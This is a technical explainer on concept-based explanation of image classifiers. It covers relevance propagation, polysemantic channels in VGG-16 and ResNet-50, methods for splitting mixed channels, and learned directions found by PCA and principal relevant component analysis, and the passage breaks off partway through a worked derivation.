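# Polysemantic channels in concept-based explanation, and learned directions as a remedy

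## How channel-based concept explanation works

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs in terms people can understand. For an image classifier, it breaks a single prediction down into contributions from concepts a person could name, such as fur, an eye or a red spot. The simplest way to get these concepts is to use units the network already contains. Convolutional networks store their intermediate results in channels, and one line of work treats each channel as a concept and measures how much it contributed to the prediction.

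However, a channel can respond to several unrelated things, and its score then combines them. Some researchers have therefore replaced channels with learned directions, which are weighted combinations of channels that an algorithm finds from data. Channels and any proposed replacement can be judged on whether the units together account for the prediction and whether each unit represents one concept. A method can do well on the first criterion but badly on the second.

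### Channels and activation vectors

A convolutional layer consists of a set of filters, each a small array of learned weights. At every position in the image (or in the previous layer's output), each filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) usually then sets negative sums to zero. The grid of numbers that one filter produces is called a channel. A layer with n filters outputs n channels, which form a block with a height, a width and a depth of n.

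Each position in the block has one number from each channel, and these n numbers form the activation vector for that position. In VGG-16, an image classifier used in many of these experiments, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, so each image yields 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each. A channel consists of the values of one coordinate of these vectors across all positions.

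### What a heatmap leaves out

Before concept-based methods, the usual explanation of an image classifier's decision was a heatmap. An attribution method gives every pixel a share of the score for the predicted class, and the heatmap displays these shares as colours. This shows where the influential pixels are, but not which property of those pixels mattered.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts was decisive, or how much they mattered compared with the plumage. The problem is general for bird classifiers, because their heatmaps almost always highlight the head or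 upper body, whatever the species.

Brightness can also mislead about how much a region contributed to the score. In a picture of a dog from the same paper, the eye stands out in the heatmap because its contribution is concentrated in a few pixels. The fur contributed more in total, but its contribution is spread over much of the image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The channel-based method that Achtibat and colleagues propose builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for producing heatmaps. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP. The technique starts from the output score for one class and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, to the pixels. The quantity it passes is called relevance.

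Take a unit j and the units i that feed into it. Each input contributes the product of its activation and the connecting weight, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the contributions add up to $z_j$. The basic rule divides j's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Unit i usually feeds several units in the layer above, so its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from them, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged.

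Suppose unit j has relevance 2 and two inputs, which contribute 3 and −1. The contributions sum to 2, so the first input receives relevance 3 and the second −1. The negative value means that the second input lowered the unit's output. In the heatmap, negative relevance likewise marks evidence against the class.

The two shares in this example again add up to 2. This holds in general, because the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ sum to one for every j. The relevance in each layer therefore has the same total, and that total is the score the explanation started from:

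$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots$$

This property, called conservation, lets someone report that a unit accounts for, say, 5 per cent of a score. But conservation is a weak test of an explanation. Bach and colleagues construct a rule for a linear classifier that conserves relevance but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction. They conclude that relevance-conserving decompositions are not unique and need not be meaningful.

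In real networks, conservation is only approximate. The basic rule breaks down when $z_j$ is close to zero, and the common remedy of adding a small constant ε to the denominator absorbs a little relevance. Most layers also add a learned constant, the bias, to each sum, and the bias can absorb some relevance, which then never reaches the inputs. According to *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), exact conservation requires rules that lose no relevance and a network in which biases do not contribute.

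Practitioners also tend to use different rules in different parts of a network. For VGG-16 and similar models, Achtibat and colleagues use the ε version in the fully connected layers near the output, a rule that counts only positive contributions in most convolutional layers, and a rule that splits relevance evenly among all connected inputs in the first layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that such mixtures match a model's behaviour better in experiments than any single rule. The drawback is that a unit's relevance depends partly on the analyst's choice of rules.

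*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that under the ε rule, when ε is small enough to ignore, a unit's relevance equals its activation multiplied by a modified gradient, which measures how the output responds to that unit. A strongly active unit therefore gets no relevance if the output does not respond to it.

LRP long needed hand-written rules for each type of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this by defining rules for 47 elementary operations instead of whole layers, and applies them to 15 architectures, including transformers. LRP is therefore not limited to convolutional networks, although the channel-based explanations below were built for them.

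### From pixels to channels

LRP assigns relevance to every unit in every intermediate layer before it reaches the pixels. Users of LRP had mostly treated these intermediate values as a by-product. Achtibat and colleagues use them as the explanation, in a method called concept relevance propagation (CRP).

1. The analyst runs the image through the network and picks the class to explain. The backward pass starts from that class's score, with all other outputs set to zero.
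2. LRP runs backwards to a chosen layer. Adding up the relevance at all positions of a channel gives the channel's score, and the scores put the channels in order.
3. For each of the top channels, the backward pass runs again with a mask, which sets the relevance of every other channel in the layer to zero. What remains flows down to the pixels and forms a heatmap for that channel alone.
4. A set of reference images, collected beforehand from a dataset, shows what the channel usually responds to. A person looks for what they have in common and gives the channel a name.

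In symbols, the third step adds one factor to the basic rule. For a unit in channel j at position (p, q), and a chosen channel c,

$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,j)} = \frac{z_{i(p,q,j)}}{z_{(p,q,j)}} \, \delta_{jc} \, R_{(p,q,j)}$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if j is the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. By conservation, the pixels of the channel's heatmap add up to the channel's score. The heatmaps of all channels in the layer, added together, give back the ordinary heatmap for the class. An analyst can also set masks in several layers at once, for example to follow how a channel for "animal on branch" draws on lower channels for wood and for colourful feathers.

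For the northern flicker, the channel heatmaps separate features that the single heatmap merged. Channels named "red spot" and "black eyes" highlight the head, and two "dots" channels highlight the torso. The dotted texture is the most relevant feature for this prediction, which the original heatmap did not indicate. The researchers acknowledge that they named the channels based on their own subjective reading of the reference images.

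An explanation is faithful to the extent that its scores match the effect of removing or changing the units they describe. Achtibat and colleagues tested the faithfulness of channel scores on 250 randomly drawn images by switching off channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 in order of relevance. Switching off the 20 most relevant of the 512 channels cut the output for the explained class by 95 per cent on average. When they started with the least relevant channels, the model's confidence stayed high until only a handful were left. The test covered only predictions that the model had made with more than 50 per cent probability. For those predictions, it is good evidence that the ranking finds the channels the network depends on, but it did not examine what those channels respond to.

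### Choosing the reference images

Readers learn what a channel means only from its reference images, so the choice of images matters. The established method, activation maximisation, selects the images on which the channel is most active. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation (RelMax), which selects the images on which the channel received the most relevance for a prediction.

Activation maximisation and RelMax can select different images. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ from two channels. An image with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 10$ activates both channels strongly, but the sum is −10, so the ReLU outputs zero and neither channel gets any relevance through this unit. An image with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ activates them weakly, but the unit outputs 1 and both channels contribute to that value. Activation maximisation would select the first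 image and RelMax the second.

The same happens in trained networks. In the first layer of a bird classifier, two channels both respond most strongly to green, and their most activating images look alike, but the RelMax images for one of them show yellow. Its weights are consistent with this, since it suppresses blue, the opposite of yellow, while the other channel suppresses red. Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the image sets chosen by the two selection methods had an average overlap below 0.3.

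Relevance scales with the output score, so RelMax is biased towards images that the model classifies with high confidence. Achtibat and colleagues suggest using activation-based and relevance-based images together, since activation shows what can excite a channel and relevance shows what the model uses it for.

### The user study

To find out whether such explanations help people, Achtibat and colleagues ran a study on the crowdworking platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, published with the journal version of the paper in 2023. They fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16. In the first copy's training images, a thick black border appeared only on 30 classes, so the model learned to rely on it. In the second copy's training images, the border appeared on every image and carried no information. Participants saw explanations of predictions and decided whether the border had influenced the model. There were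 25 participants for each of five explanation methods.

| Method | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer, came second, and Integrated Gradients, which produces fine-grained ones, did about as well as guessing. Participants nonetheless rated the CRP explanations the least clear of the five. The CRP group also saw a short text label for each concept, which a captioning model had suggested and the researchers had edited where they thought it necessary. Some of CRP's advantage may come from these labels, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the explanations. The study also used only one artefact, which was visually simple and which participants knew to look for.

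### One channel, one concept

The whole procedure depends on an assumption that the paper makes "for simplicity", that each channel stands for exactly one concept. This is partly justified because a filter applies the same weights at every position, so all the units in a channel measure the same weighted sum. But quite different image patterns can make that sum large. According to the paper's own supplement, the assumption "will in general not hold".

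Channel-based explanation can fail in two ways. Several channels may share one concept, which makes an explanation repetitive and splits the concept's score. A channel may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. A channel that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. The supplement includes a polysemantic channel that responds to both cars and coarse patterns. CRP gives such a channel one score and one name, and masking cannot separate its concepts because the mask applies to whole channels.

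The proposed remedies use directions instead of channels as the unit of explanation. An activation vector with n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the channels. Each single channel is a direction along which only that channel changes. A basis is a set of n directions such that every activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The channels form one basis, but there are infinitely many others, and an activation vector carries the same information in any of them.

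In a layer with two channels, a car might add (2, 1) to the activation vector and a reptile's scales might add (1, 2). Both channels respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. In a basis of the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), a picture of a car has the coordinates (1, 0) and a picture of scales has (0, 1), so only the choice of axes had mixed the concepts. An explanation method could in principle make this change of basis in a "virtual layer", a temporary step that leaves the network's output unchanged, and then send relevance through the new directions.

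This works as long as there are no more concepts than channels. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks often exceed that limit by giving features overlapping directions, so that a layer represents more features than it has channels. (Achtibat and colleagues use "superposition" in another sense, for heatmaps added on top of one another.) Suppose a third concept, grass, adds (1, 1) in the same two-channel layer. The activation vector (3, 3) could now mean a car together with scales, or grass alone at three times the strength. The three directions are no longer a basis, so the activations alone do not determine which reading is right. Any method that looks for more directions than there are channels needs another criterion for choosing between readings. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of features, favour readings in which few features are active.

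## What goes wrong when one channel responds to several concepts

### Two mixed channels in VGG-16

The CRP paper and its supplement describe two such channels, both in versions of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. A filter and its channel have the same number.

Filter 350 belongs to features.26, the second-to-last convolutional layer. Of the ten classes that activate it most strongly on average, eight are vehicles, such as ambulances, minibuses and fire trucks, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. Achtibat and colleagues describe the filter as a channel for cars and coarse patterns. Ranking the classes by relevance instead of activation puts alligator, limousine and crocodile at the top. The network apparently uses the coarse-pattern response mainly to recognise reptile scales, and bananas and artichokes have a similar texture.

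Filter 361 is in layer features.30 of a second version of VGG-16, which adds batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's values. The researchers found it while examining a photograph from the class "safe". The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark, and filter 361 was among the most relevant channels in that band. The images that activate the filter most show thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but the images on which it is most relevant mostly show written characters. The researchers then looked for other classes that rely on the filter and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The filter also helps the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads.

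Filter 350 is the clearer case of polysemanticity, because the cars and scales it responds to look nothing alike. Filter 361 responds to letters, whiskers and threads, which are all thin white strokes, so it could be considered a monosemantic channel with a broad concept. The supplement distinguishes polysemantic neurons from "multifaceted" ones, which respond to different forms of one concept, such as red and green apples, but the boundary depends on how broadly a person defines the concept. For someone checking whether a classifier relies on legitimate evidence, "thin white strokes" is too broad, because it covers both whiskers, which are a good reason to predict "puma", and watermarks, which are a bad reason to predict "safe".

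### One score for two uses

On the alligator image where filter 350 is most relevant, CRP ranks it second in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the total relevance (ignoring signs). This figure does not show whether the channel responded to car bodywork or to a coarse pattern. A reader who knew the channel only as "cars" would conclude that the network had found something car-like in an alligator. The label "cars and coarse patterns" is more accurate, but the reader still has to guess which of the two applies.

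The two uses can also differ in importance. On the ambulance image that activates filter 350 most strongly, the channel ranks only 27th by relevance, with 0.8 per cent of the total. Averaging the channel's importance across both uses would therefore describe neither well.

If both concepts appear in one image, their contributions to the channel's relevance can partly cancel. Suppose one concept adds 3 to the channel's relevance for a class and the other subtracts 2. The channel then scores 1 and looks unimportant, although it carried substantial evidence both for and against the class. Conservation still holds, so checking it would not reveal the cancellation. Switching the channel off would not reveal it either, because that removes both responses and measures only their joint effect.

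### Reference images that mix themes or miss one

The CRP paper usually shows eight reference images for a channel. If the channel is mixed, the images may contain two themes, and the analyst has to notice this rather than look for one description that fits them all. A single description is tempting for filter 350. Achtibat and colleagues note that alligators, crocodiles and limousines tend to be grey, and suggest that the concept centres on texture and the colour grey. An analyst cannot tell from the images alone whether grey is part of what the channel detects or a coincidence.

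When one theme dominates, the images can leave out the other. According to the supplement, even a large set may show only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts. For the six channels most relevant to the watermark on the safe, the most activating images showed no sign of lettering, so an analyst who relied on them would have missed the spurious cue. The relevance-based images for filter 361, by contrast, show mostly lettering and few whiskers or webs.

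The choice of images also depends on how the selection method summarises a channel. For channel 323 of features.28, ranking images by total activation, by total relevance or by the highest relevance at any one position produced maritime scenes. Ranking them by the highest activation at any one position produced mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. Achtibat and colleagues consider the dog legs misleading because the channel matters most for classes such as reef coral, scuba diver and tiger shark. This fairly reflects how the network normally uses the channel, but the dog legs do activate it, and relevance-based selection tends to leave out responses that rarely help a prediction. If such a response did affect a decision, the reference images would not help to explain it.

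Synthetic images have the same weakness. Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a channel as strongly as possible. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to channel 1660 of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier. This channel responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the generated image contained parts of both. They note that in other cases the image may show only one of a channel's concepts.

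### Deleting a channel that has legitimate uses

An obvious remedy for a spurious cue is to switch off the channels that detect it. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on the photograph of the safe, setting the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero one after another. They found that these channels helped the prediction but were not decisive, so the network had other evidence for the safe. For a picture of a man in swimming trunks, however, the network relied on channels for bare skin and water, and switching those off quickly reduced its confidence.

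Removing filter 361 permanently would also affect pumas and spider webs, because the network uses the same filter for them. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that such pruning may harm those classes and that a correction limited to the affected classes might be more appropriate. They infer the harm from the relevance scores, however, and did not measure accuracy on pumas or webs after deleting the filter. The loss could be small if other channels also detect thin white strokes. (Another option, covered under relevant subspaces below, is to remove a subspace that carries the watermark instead of whole channels.)

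### One concept spread over several channels

The converse problem is that several channels can respond to similar concepts. In the explanation of a picture of a hedge maze, four of the five most relevant channels in one layer of VGG-16 responded to stripes or parallel lines and highlighted the pathways. The fifth responded to green grass texture.

Grouping similar channels would shorten the explanation. Achtibat and colleagues measure similarity by comparing where two channels activate on each other's reference images. Let $z_m^q$ be the activations of channel q at all positions of image m, written as one vector. Over the k reference images of channel q, the similarity to channel p is

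$$\cos(\phi)_{qp} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{z_m^q \cdot z_m^p}{\lVert z_m^q\rVert \, \lVert z_m^p\rVert}$$

They then average this with the value computed on p's reference images. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the average ranges from 0, when the channels are never active in the same places, to 1, when their activation patterns have the same shape.

In features.40, the last convolutional layer of the batch-normalised VGG-16, this measure groups several channels around channel 446. Their reference images show typewriter and laptop keys, telephone buttons, dials and roofing shingles. A person might reasonably merge these channels into one concept, "button". To test whether the network also treats them as one, the researchers compared four of the channels on a picture of a remote control and a picture of a laptop.

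| Filter | Reference images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 357 | rectangular keyboard keys | negative | positive |
| 446 | both round and angular keys | none | none or weakly negative |

The four filters activate in partly the same places, but the network uses them to tell the two devices apart. Filter 446 matters little for either class but is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the filters into one "button" score would partly cancel their positive and negative values and hide the distinction that drove the decision. Similar activation therefore does not justify merging channels, even when a person would give them the same name.

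Another group of four channels in the same layer responds to the legs of dogs and other animals. Judging by the reference images, two of the channels respond more to bright fur and two to darker fur, and each pair has one channel for long hair and one for short hair. This looks like a single concept that varies in two ways, which a subspace would represent better than any one channel. But the labels only partly match how the network uses the channels. For a brown, long-haired dog, it relied strongly on the two channels labelled as short-haired.

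### Reading a mixed channel one class at a time

CRP can partly compensate for mixed channels. The analyst can pick a class and select the images on which the channel is most relevant to that class. Repeating this for each class that relies heavily on the channel gives several small sets of reference images instead of one mixed set. The images need no labels, because the backward pass can start from any of the network's output classes.

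When a channel responds to one concept, class-specific sets of images make that concept easier to see. Filter 457 of features.28 matters most for the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The corresponding images show red berries, red stripes and the red flesh on a hen's head, so the channel evidently detects red. Filter 361 responds to different concepts, and the class-specific sets separate them. The images for "whistle" or "can opener" contain white lettering, and those for "puma" contain whiskers. Heatmaps restricted to the filter and the class confirm that the relevance comes from the lettering and the whiskers.

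An analyst explaining a puma prediction can therefore look at the puma images and heatmap and report that the channel stands for whiskers. This is enough when the channel's concepts matter for different classes, the image contains only one of them, and the aim is to understand a single prediction. The analyst can then attribute the channel's whole score to one concept.

If both concepts appear in the image, the score has to be divided. CRP can do this when they occupy separate regions, because the relevance of a channel can be added up within any chosen region $\mathcal{I}$:

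$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

Here i runs over the pixels in the region, and θ specifies the class and the channel. If the regions cover the whole image without overlapping, their scores add up to the channel's total. But the analyst has to draw the regions and decide which concept each one contains.

Telling the concepts apart becomes difficult when they overlap. The class "mosquito net" includes watermarked images, and filter 361 could plausibly detect the thin threads of a net as well as the lettering. Where the lettering lies across the net, both may contribute to the activation of the same unit in the channel, which is a single number. The pixel heatmap might still help to distinguish them, but the watermarks are faint and easy to overlook. The class-specific images for "mosquito net" might also mix the two concepts again.

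Such overlaps may be uncommon. Hesse and colleagues argue that networks tend to combine concepts that rarely occur together, such as a beak and a car mirror. But a watermark can appear on any photograph, so this argument is weakest for the kind of cue that analysts most want to isolate. Even when class-specific images make its meaning clear, ranking the channel against others or switching it off still applies to all its concepts at once.

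### How common mixed channels are

Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that found polysemantic units to be rare in networks trained on ImageNet, but a later count suggests that their number is not negligible. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 100 most activating images, cropped them to the relevant part and passed them to CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which places similar images close together. They sorted the images into two clusters and compared the distances between clusters with the distances within them. For "a few hundred" neurons, the clusters were markedly better separated than for the rest. If that means 200 to 400, it is about 10 to 20 per cent of the layer.

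This figure is rough because there is no sharp cut-off and CLIP may measure similarity differently than the network does. For instance, neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in different clusters, which would make the neuron look polysemantic. The method can also miss polysemantic neurons. Neuron 1177 seems to respond to three concepts, so sorting its images into two clusters brought little improvement.

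Hesse and colleagues avoid CLIP and rely on how the network itself computes a channel. Their criterion for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has two steps:

1. A channel is relevant for a class if it receives more than 3 per cent of the layer's attribution for that class on more than 75 per cent of the class's training images. They compute attribution as activation multiplied by gradient. A channel that is relevant for at least two classes becomes a candidate.
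2. For each of the two classes, they calculate the channel's average relevance vector (ARV), which lists how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed to it on average. The candidate counts as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below a threshold γ, set to 0.5:

$$S_{\cos}\big(\mathrm{ARV}(t_1), \mathrm{ARV}(t_2)\big) < \gamma$$

The second step is based on the idea that a shared concept should reach the channel through similar inputs in both classes. Two breeds of dog, for example, should activate a fur channel in much the same way. For channel 1660, the vectors for digital clocks and cauliflowers have a similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold.

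The researchers chose all three thresholds by hand. To check γ, they compared the class names in WordNet, a database of relations between words, and found that almost all class pairs below 0.5 were far apart in meaning. They do not report how many channels meet the criterion, so it gives no estimate of how common polysemantic channels are. Such a count would include only strong cases anyway, since 3 per cent is more than 60 times an even share among 2,048 channels. The criterion also depends on class labels, so it would miss a channel that responds to two concepts if both matter for the same class.

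Mixed channels seem to be more common in later layers. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combine three scores for each neuron: how cleanly its most activating images fall into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how distinct the clusters are according to CLIP. In ResNet-50, later layers scored substantially higher than earlier ones. Part of this trend may come from the index itself, since labelled categories describe objects, which later layers detect, better than they describe the edges and textures detected by early layers. If the trend is real, it is a problem for channel-based explanation, because Achtibat and colleagues recommend starting with the later layers, where concepts are more specific and abstract.

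### Splitting a channel by its inputs

One alternative to learned directions is to split a mixed channel according to the lower-layer channels that drive it. For each of a neuron's 100 most activating images, Dreyer and colleagues calculate how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, and cluster these patterns. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron, and a new image is assigned to the nearest one. In an evaluation using CLIP, this separated concepts better than clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer. Hesse and colleagues change the network itself, replacing the channel with three new ones. The first two each drop the inputs that mainly serve the other concept, but both keep the inputs that belong to neither concept in particular. The third channel holds only those shared inputs, and the network subtracts it once so that they aren't counted twice and the original value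 is restored. The first two channels averaged 114 and 125 per cent of the original activation on images of their own class, and −9 and −21 per cent on images of the other class. *DUNE* (2026) also divides a unit according to its inputs, into subunits that add up exactly to the original.

Splitting a channel can undo mixing that arises when separate groups of inputs meet at that channel. It works less well when the concepts share inputs or when the lower channels are already mixed. After channel 1660 was split, faint cauliflower patterns remained in the generated image for the digital-clock channel, possibly because the two new channels still shared many inputs. *PURE* also assigns each image to only one virtual neuron, even if the image contains both concepts. And because splitting treats each channel separately, it cannot bring together a concept that is spread over several channels, like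 the animal legs. Learned directions, which combine channels, could in principle address both problems.

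## Rewriting a layer in principal components and relevant components

Using learned directions means describing the layer in a new basis and calculating how much each new axis contributed to the score. The calculation has an exact solution for any basis with perpendicular axes, so choosing a basis requires a separate criterion. The methods below choose one by how much the activations vary along each direction or by how much relevance each direction carries.

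### The virtual layer

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, insert an invertible transformation, followed immediately by its inverse, before a network's first layer. The two cancel out, so the output stays the same and the network needs no retraining. Between them the data are in another form, and LRP can assign relevance to that form by going back one more step. One of their classifiers inferred a speaker's sex from the raw waveform of a voice recording. The relevance of individual time points was spread fairly evenly over the loud parts, which explained little. When they inserted a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sound as a sum of frequencies, the relevance concentrated on a frequency between 180 and 200 Hz and its multiples, a pattern typical of female voices.

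In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022; journal version 2024), Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues use a virtual layer inside an image classifier. Let a be the activation vector at one position in a layer with n channels. The virtual layer uses an n by n orthogonal matrix U, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The columns are divided into K blocks, $U = (U_1 | \dots | U_K)$. Each block defines one concept unit, which is a direction if the block has one column and a subspace if it has several.

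The virtual layer first computes the coordinates of the activation vector in each block, $h_k = U_k^\top a$. It then converts them back into channels and adds up the results:

$$a' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k h_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top a$$

The products $U_k U_k^\top$ sum to $UU^\top$, which is the identity matrix because $U$ is orthogonal. So a' equals a, and every later layer receives the same input as in the original network. This holds for any orthogonal matrix, including a random one.

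### The relevance of a direction

Suppose LRP has already run from the output back to the reconstructed activations a' and given each channel j a relevance $R_j$. One more step takes it to the concept units. Concept unit k contributes $h_k^\top (U_k)_j$ to channel j, where $(U_k)_j$ is the jth row of $U_k$. The basic LRP rule gives the unit the corresponding fraction of the channel's relevance, and adding up over all active channels gives

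$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{h_k^\top (U_k)_j}{a'_j} R_j$$

The ratio $R_j / a'_j$ appears in every term and does not depend on the concept unit. Chormai and colleagues collect these ratios in a context vector c, with $c_j = R_j / a'_j$ for active channels and $c_j = 0$ for inactive ones. The formula then simplifies to

$$R_k = h_k^\top \sum_j (U_k)_j c_j = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

For a single direction $u$, this is the product $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$. The first factor is how much of the direction the activation vector contains, and the second is how strongly the output responds to that direction. As with a single channel, the relevance is zero if either factor is zero. Summing the relevance over all positions gives the direction's relevance for the whole image.

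The division by $a'_j$ requires that inactive channels have no relevance, which is true under the standard LRP rules. Other attribution methods lead to the same formula with a different context vector c. If relevance is activation multiplied by gradient, c is the gradient. With Integrated Gradients, c is the average gradient along a path from zero to the actual activations. Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combinations of the other units, do not fit the formula exactly, so Chormai and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the channels and use LRP for the last step to the concept units.

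Conservation follows from the same property of U that keeps the output unchanged:

$$\sum_k R_k = a^\top \Big(\sum_k U_k U_k^\top\Big) c = a^\top c = \sum_j R_j$$

The relevances of the concept units therefore add up to the same total as those of the channels. As in CRP, masking gives each unit its own heatmap. With LRP, the heatmaps of all units add up to the ordinary heatmap at every pixel. With Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, only the overall totals match, because the second step, from the units to the pixels, uses an approximation.

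### An example with two channels

Consider a layer with two channels and the context vector c = (2, 1), so that one unit of activation adds 2 to the score in channel 1 and 1 in channel 2. Suppose the class is "car". Wheels activate both channels, along the direction $u_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Feathers lower channel 1 and raise channel 2, along the direction $u_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. The output's response to them is

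$$u_1^\top c = 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, \qquad u_2^\top c = -1.2 + 0.8 = -0.4$$

The activation vector (4, 3) contains 5 units of $u_1$ and none of $u_2$. The vector (1, 7) contains 5 units of each. Multiplying these amounts by the responses gives the scores for the two directions:

| Activation | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | $u_1$ (wheels) | $u_2$ (feathers) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
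| (1, 7) | 2 | 7 | 11 | −2 | 9 |

In the second image, both channels have positive scores, so an explanation based on channels would show only evidence for "car". It would also suggest that this evidence differs from that in the first image, because most of the relevance has moved to channel 2. The scores for the directions show that the wheels contribute as much as before, and that there is also evidence against "car", since feathers lower its score by 2.

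This reading assumes that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions of real concepts. The arithmetic would be just as valid for any other pair of directions at right angles. If one axis points along the context vector, the vector (1, 7) gets a score of 9 on that axis and 0 on the other, and the evidence against the class disappears. Other axes would produce a negative score as low as −3.4. All of these explanations satisfy conservation. The virtual layer therefore guarantees that the units' scores add up to the total, but whether each unit represents one concept depends on how U was chosen. The example also uses the same context vector for both images, but in a real network it varies between images.

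### Choosing directions by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find a new basis from data. Given a large set of activation vectors, it first finds the direction along which they vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the previous ones, until it has as many directions as there are channels. PCA is fast, and these directions, called principal components, form an orthogonal matrix, so they can be used directly in a virtual layer.

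PCA uses only the activations, so it cannot distinguish variation that affects the output from variation that doesn't. With the context vector (2, 1), the activation vectors (4, 3) and (1, 9) both produce a score of 11, although they are far apart. If a dataset's activations varied mainly along the line through these two points, that line would be the first principal component, even though moving along it doesn't change the score.

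A feature can also be important to the output but account for little variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It classified both perfectly on new data, using a linear classifier on its second-to-last layer for each. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent. The first few principal components separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature but showed little trace of the hard one, so an analyst who looked only at those components would have missed half of what the network computes. The gap arose partly because networks learn easy features earlier, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard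 feature first. They report similar biases in convolutional networks.

PCA is also limited because its components must be at right angles, while the features a network uses may overlap. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, PCA did worse than most other methods in a recent benchmark of detecting concepts and steering models. It did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model represents something, but according to the survey, it still generally does worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples.

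### Choosing directions by relevance

Chormai and colleagues keep the procedure of PCA but replace variance with relevance. Their method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), looks for the d directions that together carry the most relevance on average:

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I_d$$

Here U contains only the d chosen columns, and the average runs over activation vectors and context vectors collected from many images, usually of one class. For a single direction u, the quantity to maximise is $\mathbb{E}[(u^\top a)(u^\top c)]$, which can be rewritten as

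$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top \, \mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top] \, u$$

The matrix in the middle is symmetric, so it has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only scales it, and the scaling factor, which can be negative, is its eigenvalue. The best single direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and its average relevance is half that eigenvalue. The best d directions are the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues. A standard eigenvalue solver finds them in one step, without the repeated trial runs that many learned methods need. If the context vector equals the activation vector, PRCA becomes PCA without mean subtraction.

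For the two activation vectors in the table, with c = (2, 1), the matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 12.5 \\ 12.5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

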